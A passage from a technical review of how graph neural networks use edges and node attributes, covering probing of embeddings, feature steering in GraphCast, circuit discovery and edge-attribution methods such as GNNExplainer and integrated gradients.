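| Cora | 0.81 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 46.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 | 47.3 |
| Cornell | 0.30 | 85.1 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 83.0 |

Homophily is a poor guide to whether edges help. Edges help GCN on Chameleon and hurt it badly on Cornell, although Cornell's homophily is higher. Luan and colleagues instead propose the measure $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ is the rate at which connected nodes have different labels and $p_2$ is the rate for unconnected nodes. Edges should hurt once this value reaches 0.5. It is 0.53 for Cornell and 0.49 for Chameleon, and it is at least 0.50 for all four datasets on which edges hurt the GNNs on average. The measure does not reliably predict how much edges help, however. PubMed, at 0.24, should benefit far more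 than Chameleon, but it gains almost nothing.

Whether a GCN helps also depends on how well the node attributes predict the label. Subedi and colleagues studied two product categories in which about 51% of neighbours belong to the same category. With few labels, the GCN raised the score from 0.455 to 0.572 for the category that words predicted badly, and lowered it from 0.849 to 0.819 for the one they predicted well.

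Architecture may affect how much a network relies on edges. In the GraphSAGE column, accuracy stays close to the attribute-only result both on Cornell, where edges lower accuracy, and on Chameleon, where they would have raised it. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors. A GCN blends them and applies one weight matrix to the result, so it can't drop the neighbours.

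### Using edges that are better ignored

Superfluous edges would be harmless if networks that can ignore them learned to do so. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested this on a task where the edges are pure noise. Each graph has 20 nodes with 128 random attributes apiece, and each pair of nodes has an even chance of being joined. The label is the sign of a fixed linear function of the summed attributes, so the edges have no bearing on it. The network updates node $i$ by

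$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j + b\Big)$$

and could ignore the edges by setting $W_2$ to zero. It reached 94.5% accuracy on new graphs. The same architecture, trained with every edge deleted, reached 97.5%. Whatever the second network learned was available to the first, so the first had overfitted the graph. Its weights point the same way. In follow-up runs with several kinds of random graph, $W_2$ was larger than $W_1$ whenever there were edges at all.

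The explanation is that training by gradient descent favours small weights. Consider a one-layer linear network that sums its node outputs, with a single attribute $x_i$ per node. Its output is

$$f = w_1 \sum_i x_i + w_2 \sum_i \deg(i)\, x_i$$

In a regular graph, where every node has the same number of neighbours $r$, this equals $(w_1 + r w_2)\sum_i x_i$. Suppose $r = 5$ and the task requires a combined weight of 26. Setting $w_1 = 26$ and $w_2 = 0$ ignores the edges, and the squared weights add up to 676. Setting $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$ gives the same outputs, but the squared weights add up to only 26. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training on regular graphs ends with $w_2 = r w_1$, so most of the weight goes to the neighbours even though they are irrelevant.

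On other regular graphs, the output still has the correct sign despite this, because $1 + 5r'$ is positive for any number of neighbours $r'$. But the network can misclassify a star, because its nodes have different weights. In a star with 20 nodes, the centre has 19 neighbours and a weight of 1 + 5 × 19 = 96, while each leaf has a weight of 6. If the centre's attribute is −1 and the leaves' attributes add up to 3, the true sum is 2, but the network computes −96 + 18 = −78 and picks the wrong class.

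Bechler-Speicher and colleagues ran this test too. They trained networks on graphs with five neighbours per node, then tested them without retraining on new sets of graphs that shared the same attributes and differed only in their edges. Accuracy was 100% on graphs with randomly placed edges and 75.9% on stars. Since only the edges changed, the drop shows directly that the trained networks used them. The 100% accuracy doesn't show that the networks ignored edges, because the same weights produced it and a network can use an input heavily without any visible effect on accuracy.

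The evidence from two real protein datasets was weaker. On Enzymes, a network without edges scored 64.2%, while the same kind of network with edges scored 58.2%. On Proteins, the scores were 74.1% and 73.1%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

In the main recent replication, *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), Coupette, Wayland and colleagues tuned GAT, GCN and GIN models on 13 graph classification datasets and on five altered versions of each: no edges, all possible edges, random edges, random attributes, and attributes that only give each node a unique identifier. They then compared 100 runs of the best model for each version. Removing the edges improved results on Enzymes and made no significant difference on Proteins. Models did best on the original version of only three datasets (COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1), as one would expect if both attributes and edges matter. On five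 others, including Proteins and two sets of Reddit discussions, neither the original attributes nor the original edges gave the expected advantage.

Coupette and colleagues retrained and retuned the networks for every version of a dataset, so their results describe what message-passing networks can exploit in the datasets. A tie could also mean that the edges are informative but repeat what the attributes already supply.

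Molecule datasets gave a similar result. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's benchmarks, replaced the edges with a Cayley graph, a fixed pattern that is unrelated to the molecule and gives every node the same number of neighbours. The Cayley graph matched or beat the real edges in five of nine experiments, which is consistent with the idea that regular graphs do less harm.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had proposed a remedy of this kind. They added edges between nodes with few neighbours until the variation in degree fell to 80% or 50% of its original value, and marked the added edges so the network could tell them from the real ones. Average performance rose in all 44 combinations of four architectures and 11 datasets. But on Enzymes and D&D, another protein dataset, no architecture beat the network without edges, even with the added edges. Extra edges also shorten the paths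 between distant nodes, so part of the gain may come from reducing oversquashing.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the reverse, a penalty that limits how many edges the network effectively uses. They prove that using more edges makes node embeddings smoother, which makes the training labels easier to fit and overfitting more likely. On Proteins, however, accuracy kept rising as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges, up to the complete graph. The two results may not conflict, since Wang and colleagues study the labelling of nodes within one graph and the Proteins task is to label whole graphs. For the same reason, either remedy might not work in the other setting.

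### Recovering a deleted attribute from the edges

Deleting an attribute removes it from $X$, but the edges may still contain information about it. If people tend to befriend others their own age, a friendship network contains some information about age even when nobody's age is in the data.

Sato (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks can Recover the Hidden Features*, proved how far this can go. Each node $v$ has a hidden vector $z_v$, and an edge runs from $v$ to $u$ exactly when $\lVert z_v - z_u \rVert < s(z_v)$, where the threshold $s$ may vary from region to region. The GNN never receives the hidden vectors. Its inputs are the edges, each node's degree, the number of nodes $n$, and identifying marks on $m$ randomly chosen nodes. Rotating or shifting all the hidden vectors together leaves the edges as they were, so recovery can only succeed up to such a movement. The error measure allows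 for this:

$$d(\hat{Z}, Z) = \min_{P^\top P = I} \frac{1}{n} \lVert C\hat{Z} - CZP \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\hat{Z}$ contains the network's estimates, $C$ subtracts the average from each column and $P$ is a rotation or reflection. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any $\delta > 0$, there is a number $m$ of marks and a sequence of GNNs for which the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1 - \delta$ once the graph is large enough.

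The proof constructs the network. An edge in a crowded region spans a shorter distance than one in a sparse region, but the graph doesn't record lengths, so the network has to estimate them. Its first layers simulate a random walk. How often the walk visits each node in the long run shows how crowded the node's region is, and the network uses this to estimate the edge lengths. Later layers compute shortest paths to the marked nodes and use the distances to place those nodes on a map. Every other node takes the coordinates of its nearest marked node.

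The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In Sato's experiments, a network built to follow the proof recovered the hidden vectors well. Ordinary GIN and GAT networks were mediocre at this, even though they were trained with the true vectors as targets. The theorem also assumes that degrees grow with the graph, whereas nodes in Cora have only four neighbours on average.

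Even so, the purpose-built network extracted useful information from real graphs. Sato removed all attributes from seven benchmark datasets, ran the network on the edges, and fitted a simple classifier to the output with 20 labelled nodes per class. This classifier's accuracy was 67.1% on Cora and 52.8% on Amazon Computers. A classifier given only the degrees, graph size and marks reached 12.2% and 18.5%, respectively.

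This complicates every experiment that deletes attributes and retrains. If accuracy doesn't drop, the original network may not have used the attributes, or the new one may have reconstructed what it needed from the edges. The new network can only reconstruct attributes that influenced the edges, so it couldn't recover a number assigned to each node at random.

### Networks trained without class labels

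There is less evidence on unsupervised networks. Lapenna and De Bacco (2025), in *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?*, trained four kinds of GNN, two of them graph autoencoders, to predict missing edges, a task that requires no class labels. They compared these with probabilistic graphical models, which assign nodes to groups and use the groups to estimate the chance of an edge. Such models can work from edges alone, but a GNN needs an initial vector at each node.

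Lapenna and De Bacco gave the GNNs either the dataset's own attributes or, for each node, its row of the adjacency matrix, which lists its known neighbours. The GNNs performed similarly with either input on most datasets. The exception was Peptides, which has only nine attributes per node. There, the GNNs did much better with the list of neighbours. When the attributes were reduced to a single cluster number, the GNNs got worse on every dataset, while a graphical model with a one-number input performed about as well as the others. Scrambling each node's attribute values also hurt the GNNs, especially GAT, more than the graphical model.

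These results support the claim that the GNN architectures depended on rich input vectors and didn't rely on the edges instead when the vectors were poor. They also show that attributes and edges can't always be separated. When a node's attributes are a list of its neighbours, an explanation based on those attributes is also based on links.

Models that perform similarly can learn different representations. In Lapenna and De Bacco's experiments on Citeseer, GAT and the graphical models predicted edges about equally well but grouped the nodes differently. One graphical model found many small groups, whereas the GAT embeddings had one dominant cluster.

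*Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial graphs to vary separately how strongly the edges and the attributes reflected the groups of nodes. It tested Deep Graph Infomax (DGI), which trains a GNN to tell the real graph from a corrupted copy. Clustering DGI's embeddings never beat the better of two simple baselines, one using only attributes and the other only edges. DMoN, a GNN that trains directly on a clustering objective, did well even when the edges were close to random. *Synthetic Graph Generation to Benchmark Graph Learning* (2022) reported the same pattern. The training objective therefore affects whether a GNN benefits from having both edges and attributes.

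Unsupervised training can even produce embeddings that are less useful than the raw attributes. *Latent Space Graph-fused LASSO for Clustering in Attributed Graphs* (2025) built graphs of 120 nodes in which both edges and attributes indicated the groups. Standard k-means clustering of the raw attributes recovered the groups better than DGI or GraphMAE, which trains a GNN to fill in hidden attributes. The graphs were small, though, and a clustering score can miss information that an embedding stores in some other form.

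Coupette and colleagues propose a check that needs neither labels nor a trained network. For each pair of nodes, they compute one distance from the attributes and another from the edges. They scale each set of distances so that its largest is 1, then average the absolute difference between the two distances over all pairs. A result near zero means attributes and edges arrange the nodes in almost the same way. Comparing performance with and without one of them can then hardly show which one a network used.

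A direct way to test what a particular unsupervised network relies on is to change an input, keep the weights fixed and measure how far the embedding moves, as in the three-paper example when the word "graph" was removed from paper A. The performance comparisons above don't do this for unsupervised networks. Methods such as TACENR, which gives importance scores for a single node's embedding, do start from the trained embedding.

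## Testing what information an embedding contains

Researchers can also study a trained network without changing its inputs. They test which properties of a graph a simple predictive model, called a probe, can recover from the network's embeddings.

### How a probe works

Probing takes five steps:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on many nodes or graphs and store their embeddings.
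3. Compute the property for each of them, such as the number of rings in a molecule.
4. Fit a simple predictor, usually a linear one, to part of the data.
5. Score its predictions on the rest.

For a numerical property, the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2}{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the true value, $\hat{p}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{p}$ the average. Perfect predictions give 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. For a yes-or-no property, researchers often report the AUC. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with the property above a random case without it, so guessing gives 50%.

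A probe can score highly on an untrained network. For example, if every node starts with the value 1 and adds its neighbors' values to its own, each node ends up with its degree plus one, so a probe can recover the degree exactly. Probing an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, therefore shows how much of a score comes from the architecture, and probing the raw attributes shows how much was available without any network.

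Another control tests the probe itself by retraining it with the property values shuffled among the graphs or replaced with random ones. If the score stays high, the probe is memorising its training data. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 review by Yonatan Belinkov, includes such a control task among the basic components of the method. One argument for linear probes is that they have less capacity to memorise the data or work out the property themselves. Another is that later layers can easily use any information a linear probe can extract.

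### Structural properties in embeddings that don't use a GNN

*Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings* (Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of five embedding methods, none of them a message-passing network. DeepWalk and two versions of node2vec learn a vector for each node from random walks. A fourth method does the same in a curved (hyperbolic) space. The fifth, SDNE, compresses each node's list of neighbours. All five learn from the edges alone.

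Bonner and colleagues tested whether probes could predict seven structural properties of nodes in six graphs, including a fruit fly's neural connections, a flight network and Facebook friendships. The properties were degree, degree divided by the size of the graph, number of triangles, clustering (how often two neighbours are themselves neighbours) and three measures of a node's importance: eigenvector centrality, PageRank and betweenness. Because a few nodes have very large values, they sorted the values into up to six classes by order of magnitude. The table gives the percentage of Facebook nodes that a small neural network put in the right class.

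| Property | Always guessing the commonest class | DeepWalk | SDNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30.0 | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| Number of triangles | 30.3 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 30.7 | 62.9 | 28.6 |

The probe on DeepWalk's embeddings was barely more accurate than guessing for the two simple properties, but twice as accurate as guessing for eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours score highly. Such nodes tend to sit together in a dense part of the graph, and DeepWalk gives nearby nodes similar embeddings. The probe may therefore have predicted centrality from a node's location. SDNE's figures are below the guessing rate, but its probe did better than guessing on macro-F1, which weights all classes equally. In the 2019 journal version, SDNE had the best macro-F1 for betweenness on two graphs.

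Bonner and colleagues compared the probes only with guessing rules. That is a reasonable baseline for DeepWalk, whose untrained embeddings are random vectors unrelated to the graph. It would be too weak for a GNN, because even an untrained GNN passes messages along the graph's real edges.

### Chemical properties in trained and untrained networks

*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) tested untrained networks as well as trained ones. It probed a GCN, a GIN and four graph transformers, which let every node exchange information with every other node. The trained networks had learned to predict an energy gap from a molecule's atoms and bonds. The linear probes were trained on 100,000 molecules to detect ten substructures, such as benzene rings, and to predict measures of the molecule's three-dimensional shape, which the networks never received as input.

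| Network | Substructures, untrained (AUC, %) | Substructures, trained (AUC, %) | Shape, untrained ($R^2$) | Shape, trained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.5 | 92.5 | no result | no result |
| GIN | 89.7 | 79.9 | −0.55 | −139.4 |
| Graphormer | 97.5 | 96.5 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 98.1 | 97.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 96.3 | 99.3 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

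GRPE scored as well on substructures with random weights as it did after training (see the untrained columns), so its trained score is not evidence that it learned to recognise them. Training lowered the substructure scores of four of the six networks. The shape scores are better evidence of learning, because training raised them substantially in three transformers.

Adding up the raw attributes of a molecule's atoms, with no network, was also a strong control. It gave an average AUC of 84.4% for substructures, higher than the trained GIN's. For aromatic rings it gave 97.2%, partly because the attributes already record whether an atom belongs to a ring. The trained GCN gave 99.3% for aromatic rings.

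Scores also varied by layer. In the GCN and GraphGPS, scores for substructures were highest after the first layer and declined towards the output. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the last layers specialising in the energy gap. A probe of the final embedding can therefore miss information that earlier layers contained.

All these networks learned from labelled examples. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings* (Wang, Kaddour and colleagues, 2023) presents three categories of probing tasks for molecule embeddings learned without labels.

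### Counting squares

Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2025), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, probed for properties from graph theory instead of chemistry. They built 2,000 random graphs and attached a 3×3 grid, a five-node "house" or both to each. The network had to recognise the graphs with both. A grid contains four squares, a house contains one and the random part contains none, so the graphs with both are exactly those with five squares.

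The number of squares was usually the easiest property to recover after pooling, with a best $R^2$ of 0.93 for GIN, 0.87 for GAT and 0.86 for GCN. But the number of squares is closely related to the class label. If half the graphs had both shapes, a quarter had only the grid and a quarter only the house, a probe could predict 5 squares for one class and 2.5, the average, for the other from a representation that contained only the label. Its $R^2$ would be 0.58. GAT's last two layers scored 0.64 and 0.63, so they may contain little beyond the label. GIN's 0.93 is harder to explain this way. Across models, the highest probe score had a correlation of 0.992 with accuracy, as expected if the probes partly measured how well the network had separated the classes.

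The second dataset, ClinTox, contains 1,491 drug compounds, labelled as toxic or not. In GIN's pooled embedding, the probes recovered the average degree with an $R^2$ of 0.81 and the spectral radius, a measure of overall connectivity, with an $R^2$ of 0.74. By the last layer, the score for the spectral radius had fallen to 0.07, and the probe for average degree failed to converge. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues relate both properties to what chemists know about toxicity, but they don't report results for an untrained network or shuffled targets, so the pooled embedding's scores could come from the architecture rather than from training.

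A probe can score highly because of how its input data was prepared. Before pooling, a molecule has one vector per atom. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues joined these vectors into one long list and filled the unused places with zeros. Probes recovered the number of atoms with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 at every message-passing layer, but only 0.41 after pooling. Before pooling, a probe can infer the number of atoms from the zeros alone, whatever the network has learned.

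### Contained but not used

A probe can predict a property from an embedding even when the network's output doesn't depend on that property. Suppose a layer gives each paper in a graph two numbers: how many of its neighbours contain the word "protein", and how many neighbours it has. The output layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0. A paper with three neighbours, two of which contain "protein", has the embedding (2, 3) and the output 2. Adding a neighbour without the word changes the embedding to (2, 4), but the output is still 2. A probe recovers the number of neighbours from this embedding with an $R^2$ of 1. This is a counterexample to the argument by Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues that a property is useful for the network's task if a probe can predict it from an embedding.

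A property can be read from an embedding even when the network had no access to it. For example, document classes can be read from Cora embeddings learned without labels.

Trained networks store information their task doesn't require, as Ravichander and colleagues showed for networks that process text in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They used artificial data in which they could control whether a property was relevant to the task. Probes predicted the property well above chance even when it was random noise. Narrower networks did the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite this work to warn against treating their own probe scores as evidence that a network uses the information.

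To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to change the property. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took a step in this direction with pairs of molecules. They removed one substructure from each molecule, such as a nitro group, and filled the open bonds with hydrogen. For each pair they computed the difference between the two embeddings,

$$v_i = z_i - z_i'$$

where $z_i$ belongs to the original molecule and $z_i'$ to the altered one. In both the GCN and GraphGPS, removing a nitro group moved the embeddings in nearly the same direction for all molecules. A single axis was enough to separate the originals from the altered copies.

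This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the embedding moved when only the molecule changed. It shows that the embedding depends on the atoms of the nitro group, but not that the network represents the group as a unit. Removing the group also removes one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, so a network that only counted atoms would respond consistently too. The result also doesn't show whether the predicted energy gap depends on that direction. Researchers could test this by erasing the direction from the embedding and checking whether the prediction changes, as some have done with language models. Akhondzadeh and colleagues left this to future work.

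### When a probe fails

A low score is also ambiguous, because the embedding may contain the information in a form the probe can't use. Suppose an embedding consists of one number $h$, which is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the property is whether $h$ is nonzero. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0. Yet $h^2$ is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, so a probe that could square $h$ would always be right. Superposition can similarly prevent linear probes from detecting information.

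A probe can also fail for technical reasons. Something must have gone wrong in fitting the probe for the trained GIN, which had an $R^2$ of −139.4. Missing information alone can't explain a score that low, because a probe that ignored the embedding and always predicted the average would score about zero.

Showing that an embedding lacks some information requires an argument that covers every possible probe. Jahin, Knoblock and Pujara combined such an argument with a probing experiment in *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (July 2026). Their graphs represent optimisation problems, with an edge between a variable and each constraint it occurs in. They studied whether embeddings contain the number of connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. This number matters because each piece is a problem that can be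 solved independently.

On 300 random graphs, the probe predicted the number of components with an $R^2$ of 0.23. On graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can't tell apart, the $R^2$ fell to −0.01, even though the number of components varied much more (a variance of 26.37, against 0.22 on the random graphs). Here the probe failed because the embeddings lack the information. Jahin and colleagues proved that their type of network gives such graphs identical embeddings whatever its weights, and they confirmed this for ten architectures. The 0.23 on random graphs presumably came from other properties that correlate with the number of components.

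Jahin and colleagues then added to each node's inputs the probabilities that a random walk from that node is back where it started after various numbers of steps. These probabilities separate one long ring from several rings of four nodes, for example, because the probability after four steps is 3/8 on the long ring and 1/2 on the short ones. With these inputs, the score on the indistinguishable graphs rose to 0.51, so the probe could detect the information once the embeddings contained it.

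Complete failures of this kind should be rare in practice. Jahin and colleagues checked 7,140 pairs of random problems of the same size from each family, and the test distinguished every pair. Individual nodes with indistinguishable surroundings were more common, occurring in 12.0% of problems in one family and 6.3% in another.

### Changing a feature inside a weather model

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed mainly for language models, doesn't require choosing properties in advance. It learns a large set of directions such that each embedding is approximately a sum of a few of them. Because there can be more directions than coordinates, it can in principle separate concepts that are in superposition.

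MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied this tool to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting system. GraphCast is a GNN with 40,962 nodes spread over the globe. It learned to predict the next state of the atmosphere from 40 years of weather data. After the eighth of its 16 message-passing layers, each node has an embedding $v$ with 512 coordinates, which the autoencoder approximates as

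$$v \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} \alpha_j w_j, \qquad \text{with at most 32 of the } \alpha_j \text{ different from zero}$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is its strength at that node.

One feature, number 3243, was active where there were tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette measured how well each feature alone identified the nodes inside a cyclone with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cyclones and false alarms. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, while the best single coordinate of the embedding scored 0.01, so the information was spread over many coordinates.

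They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so cycles alone aren't evidence of learning. Most of these features marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained model's features looked more closely related to the weather. They made this comparison by eye.

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. Their procedure amounts to replacing each embedding $v$ with

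$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \gamma\, \alpha_f w_f$$

where $f$ is the cyclone feature. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 makes the feature 10% stronger, and a $\gamma$ of −0.1 makes it 10% weaker. They repeated the change at each of the 40 steps of a ten-day forecast. If later layers use the feature as a measure of the storm, a higher $\gamma$ should produce a stronger hurricane.

The predicted storm did become steadily stronger as $\gamma$ increased over seven values from −0.5 to 0.5. Its path stayed roughly the same and it still died out over land, except at 0.5, where it grew without limit, which is physically impossible. For moderate changes, wind speed and air pressure also stayed in the balance that physics requires. Other cyclones responded similarly.

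The experiment shows that later layers use this direction to forecast a storm's strength, which a probe score could not have shown. It doesn't identify the weather inputs that activate the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette also leave open whether the storms look realistic because the model has a full internal concept of a cyclone or because later layers can correct a disturbed state.

MacMillan and Ouellette have no such evidence for two other features, which followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year. GraphCast receives no data on ice, so it may have inferred the ice extent from the weather. But the features may instead respond only to the season, since sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons. The researchers say they have shown only a correlation.

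### Finding the connections that carry out an algorithm

In *MINAR* (February 2026), He, Jenne and colleagues moved from studying single features to studying circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that together carry out a computation. They believe theirs is the first automated search for circuits in GNNs. They chose networks that learn known algorithms so that they could check the result.

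The first network computed the shortest distance from a source node to nodes up to two steps away. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \{d_u + w_{uv}\}$$

where $d_v$ is the current estimate for node $v$ and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge. A message-passing layer that takes the minimum over neighbours can copy this rule almost directly. The network had 18,240 connections between its artificial neurons, and training penalised large weights so that most connections would become unnecessary.

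MINAR runs the network on a normal graph and on a corrupted copy, here one in which every edge has length zero and the source mark is reversed. For the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the basic score is

$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

averaged over all nodes and graphs. The first factor is the change in neuron $i$'s value between the two runs. The second measures how strongly the difference between the two outputs responds to neuron $j$. The product estimates how much the output would change if this one connection carried the corrupted value. MINAR then selects the connections with the highest scores and completes them into paths from input to output.

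The resulting circuit had ten connections, which, according to earlier theory, is the smallest number that can carry out the algorithm. When he and colleagues kept only these ten, the network's relative error on new graphs was 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. When they removed the ten and kept all the others, the error rose to 21,871. This was an easy case, however, because training had already pruned the network so heavily that picking the connections with the largest weights found the same circuit.

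A second network had to compute distances and also report which nodes one can reach from the source. For the second task it received a separate source mark, and it could have used breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the source one step at a time. MINAR's circuit of 11 connections showed that it did something else:

$$\text{reachability score} = -0.2927 \times \text{internal distance} + 2.6463$$

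The score is positive when the internal distance is below about 9, so the network classifies a node as reachable if it is close enough. Sufficiently long edges should make this shortcut fail, but the test graphs didn't reveal it, since accuracy on them was 100%. A probe for reachability would also have succeeded, without showing how the network obtained the answer. Keeping only the circuit gave 98.3% accuracy. Removing it gave 82.0%, the same as classifying every node as reachable.

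He and colleagues also studied a network with 99,712 connections that had learned seven algorithms together, with test accuracies from 36% to 98%. Its circuits were larger and less clean. Three algorithms that depend on edge lengths shared many connections, as did depth-first search and two tasks that people usually solve with it. This overlap suggests that the network reuses connections for related tasks, but it doesn't show what those connections compute.

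## Tracing an embedding back to edges and attributes

A circuit shows how a network computes something internally, but someone puzzled by an embedding more often wants to know which edges and attributes of the input produced it. Most methods for finding these adapt earlier methods for explaining predicted labels, where the quantity to explain is the probability of the predicted class.

### Explaining a predicted label

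To choose the subgraph that GNNExplainer returns, Ying and colleagues use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They look for the small subgraph that shares the most of it with the prediction. A graph has too many subgraphs to check them all. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a mask value $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the messages along the edge by this value, and adjusts all the values by gradient descent. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the usual loss as

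$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \Omega, X) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $A$ is the matrix of edges, $\Omega$ contains the mask values, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The first term is small when the model gives $\hat{y}$ a high probability on the masked graph. The second penalises large explanations. $H(\Omega)$ is largest when the mask values are near one half, so the third term pushes them towards 0 or 1. The search starts from random mask values, so two runs can return different explanations.

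Suppose a network gives its predicted class the probability $\sigma(3a + 0.1b - 2c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the mask values of three edges and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With all three edges, the probability is 0.75. Setting $c$ to 0 raises it to 0.96, so the first term of the loss is smallest for the mask (1, 1, 0), and the network is more confident on the explanation than on the full graph. With a size penalty of 0.01 per edge, $b$ also goes to 0, because keeping it lowers the first term by only 0.005. Edge $c$ then has the same score as $b$, even though $c$ greatly lowers the probability of the predicted class and $b$ barely changes it.

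For attributes, GNNExplainer learns a second mask $F$ and replaces the attributes with

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

where $X_S$ contains the real values and $Z$ contains values drawn at random from the data. Setting an attribute to zero would have no effect where it is already zero, even if the absence of a word matters. Drawing a replacement value avoids this. All nodes in the explanation share the same mask, so it can show that the word "protein" matters but not in which paper.

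Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs such as BA-Shapes, a 300-node random graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached and some extra random edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside all houses. They counted the edges of the attached shapes as the correct explanation, and by this measure GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients and attention weights.

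An edge's gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the edge's weight. In the three-edge example, the gradients of the sum inside $\sigma$ are 3, 0.1 and −2, so they preserve both the direction and the size of each effect. They also take little compute, since one backward pass through the network computes them all. But *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (Daza, Chu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative input, which can hide an edge's influence.

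Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a path. If $a$ is the list of edge weights, $a'$ is a baseline, usually all zeros, and $f$ is the output, the score of edge $e$ is

$$\text{IG}_e = (a_e - a'_e) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)}{\partial a_e}\, dt$$

In effect, integrated gradients strengthens all the edges together and scores each one by the changes it causes along the way. The scores add up to $f(a) - f(a')$. Suppose two edges each bring a node the same word, and the output is $\min(1, a + b)$. With both edges present, both gradients are zero, and deleting either edge alone doesn't change the output. But on the path from no edges to both, the output rises until each edge is at half strength, so integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5. The drawback is that the path includes graphs with fractional edges, which may be unlike anything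 in the training data.

He and Mishne showed that GNNExplainer's masks are closely related to gradients. If an edge's gradient has the same sign at every mask value from 0 to 1, the best mask value is 1 when the gradient is positive and 0 when it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. In one test, a one-layer linear network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs where nearly all nodes were grey. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with those from a simple rule that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. Edges to grey neighbours, which are irrelevant, and edges to neighbours of the minority colour, which count against the prediction, both scored near zero. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class recovered the evidence against the prediction.

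The match was weaker, at 0.85, for a four-layer network that computed the distance to the nearest infected node. Few gradients changed sign as the mask value varied on real node classification datasets, but nearly all did on graph classification datasets. The theory's main assumption therefore fails for graph classification, although the masks still tended to resemble the rule. The analysis also mostly covers linear networks with two classes and considers edges one at a time, so it doesn't describe how a mask handles edges that matter only in combination.

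Even in a linear network, the gradient with respect to an edge's weight $\omega$ can differ from the effect of deleting the edge. A message may cross the same edge in two successive layers, there and back, so that the output contains $\omega^2$. At $\omega = 1$ the gradient is 2, but deleting the edge lowers the output by only 1. He and Mishne proved that the two scores match in linear networks if each layer has its own copy of the edge's weight.

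### Choosing a number to explain

All these methods need a single number $f$, but an embedding is a vector. The simplest way to get a number is a deletion test, which removes an edge or attribute and measures how much the embedding changes. The result depends on the distance measure. Suppose a node's embedding is (3, 4), deleting edge A changes it to (6, 8), and deleting edge B changes it to (4, 3). Edge A matters more under Euclidean distance (5 versus about 1.4), but edge B matters more under cosine distance, because deleting A doesn't change the embedding's direction.

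| Quantity | Full graph | Without A | Without B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the original | 0 | 5 | 1.41 | A |
| Cosine similarity to the original | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | B |
| Length of the embedding | 5 | 10 | 5 | A |
| First coordinate | 3 | 6 | 4 | A |
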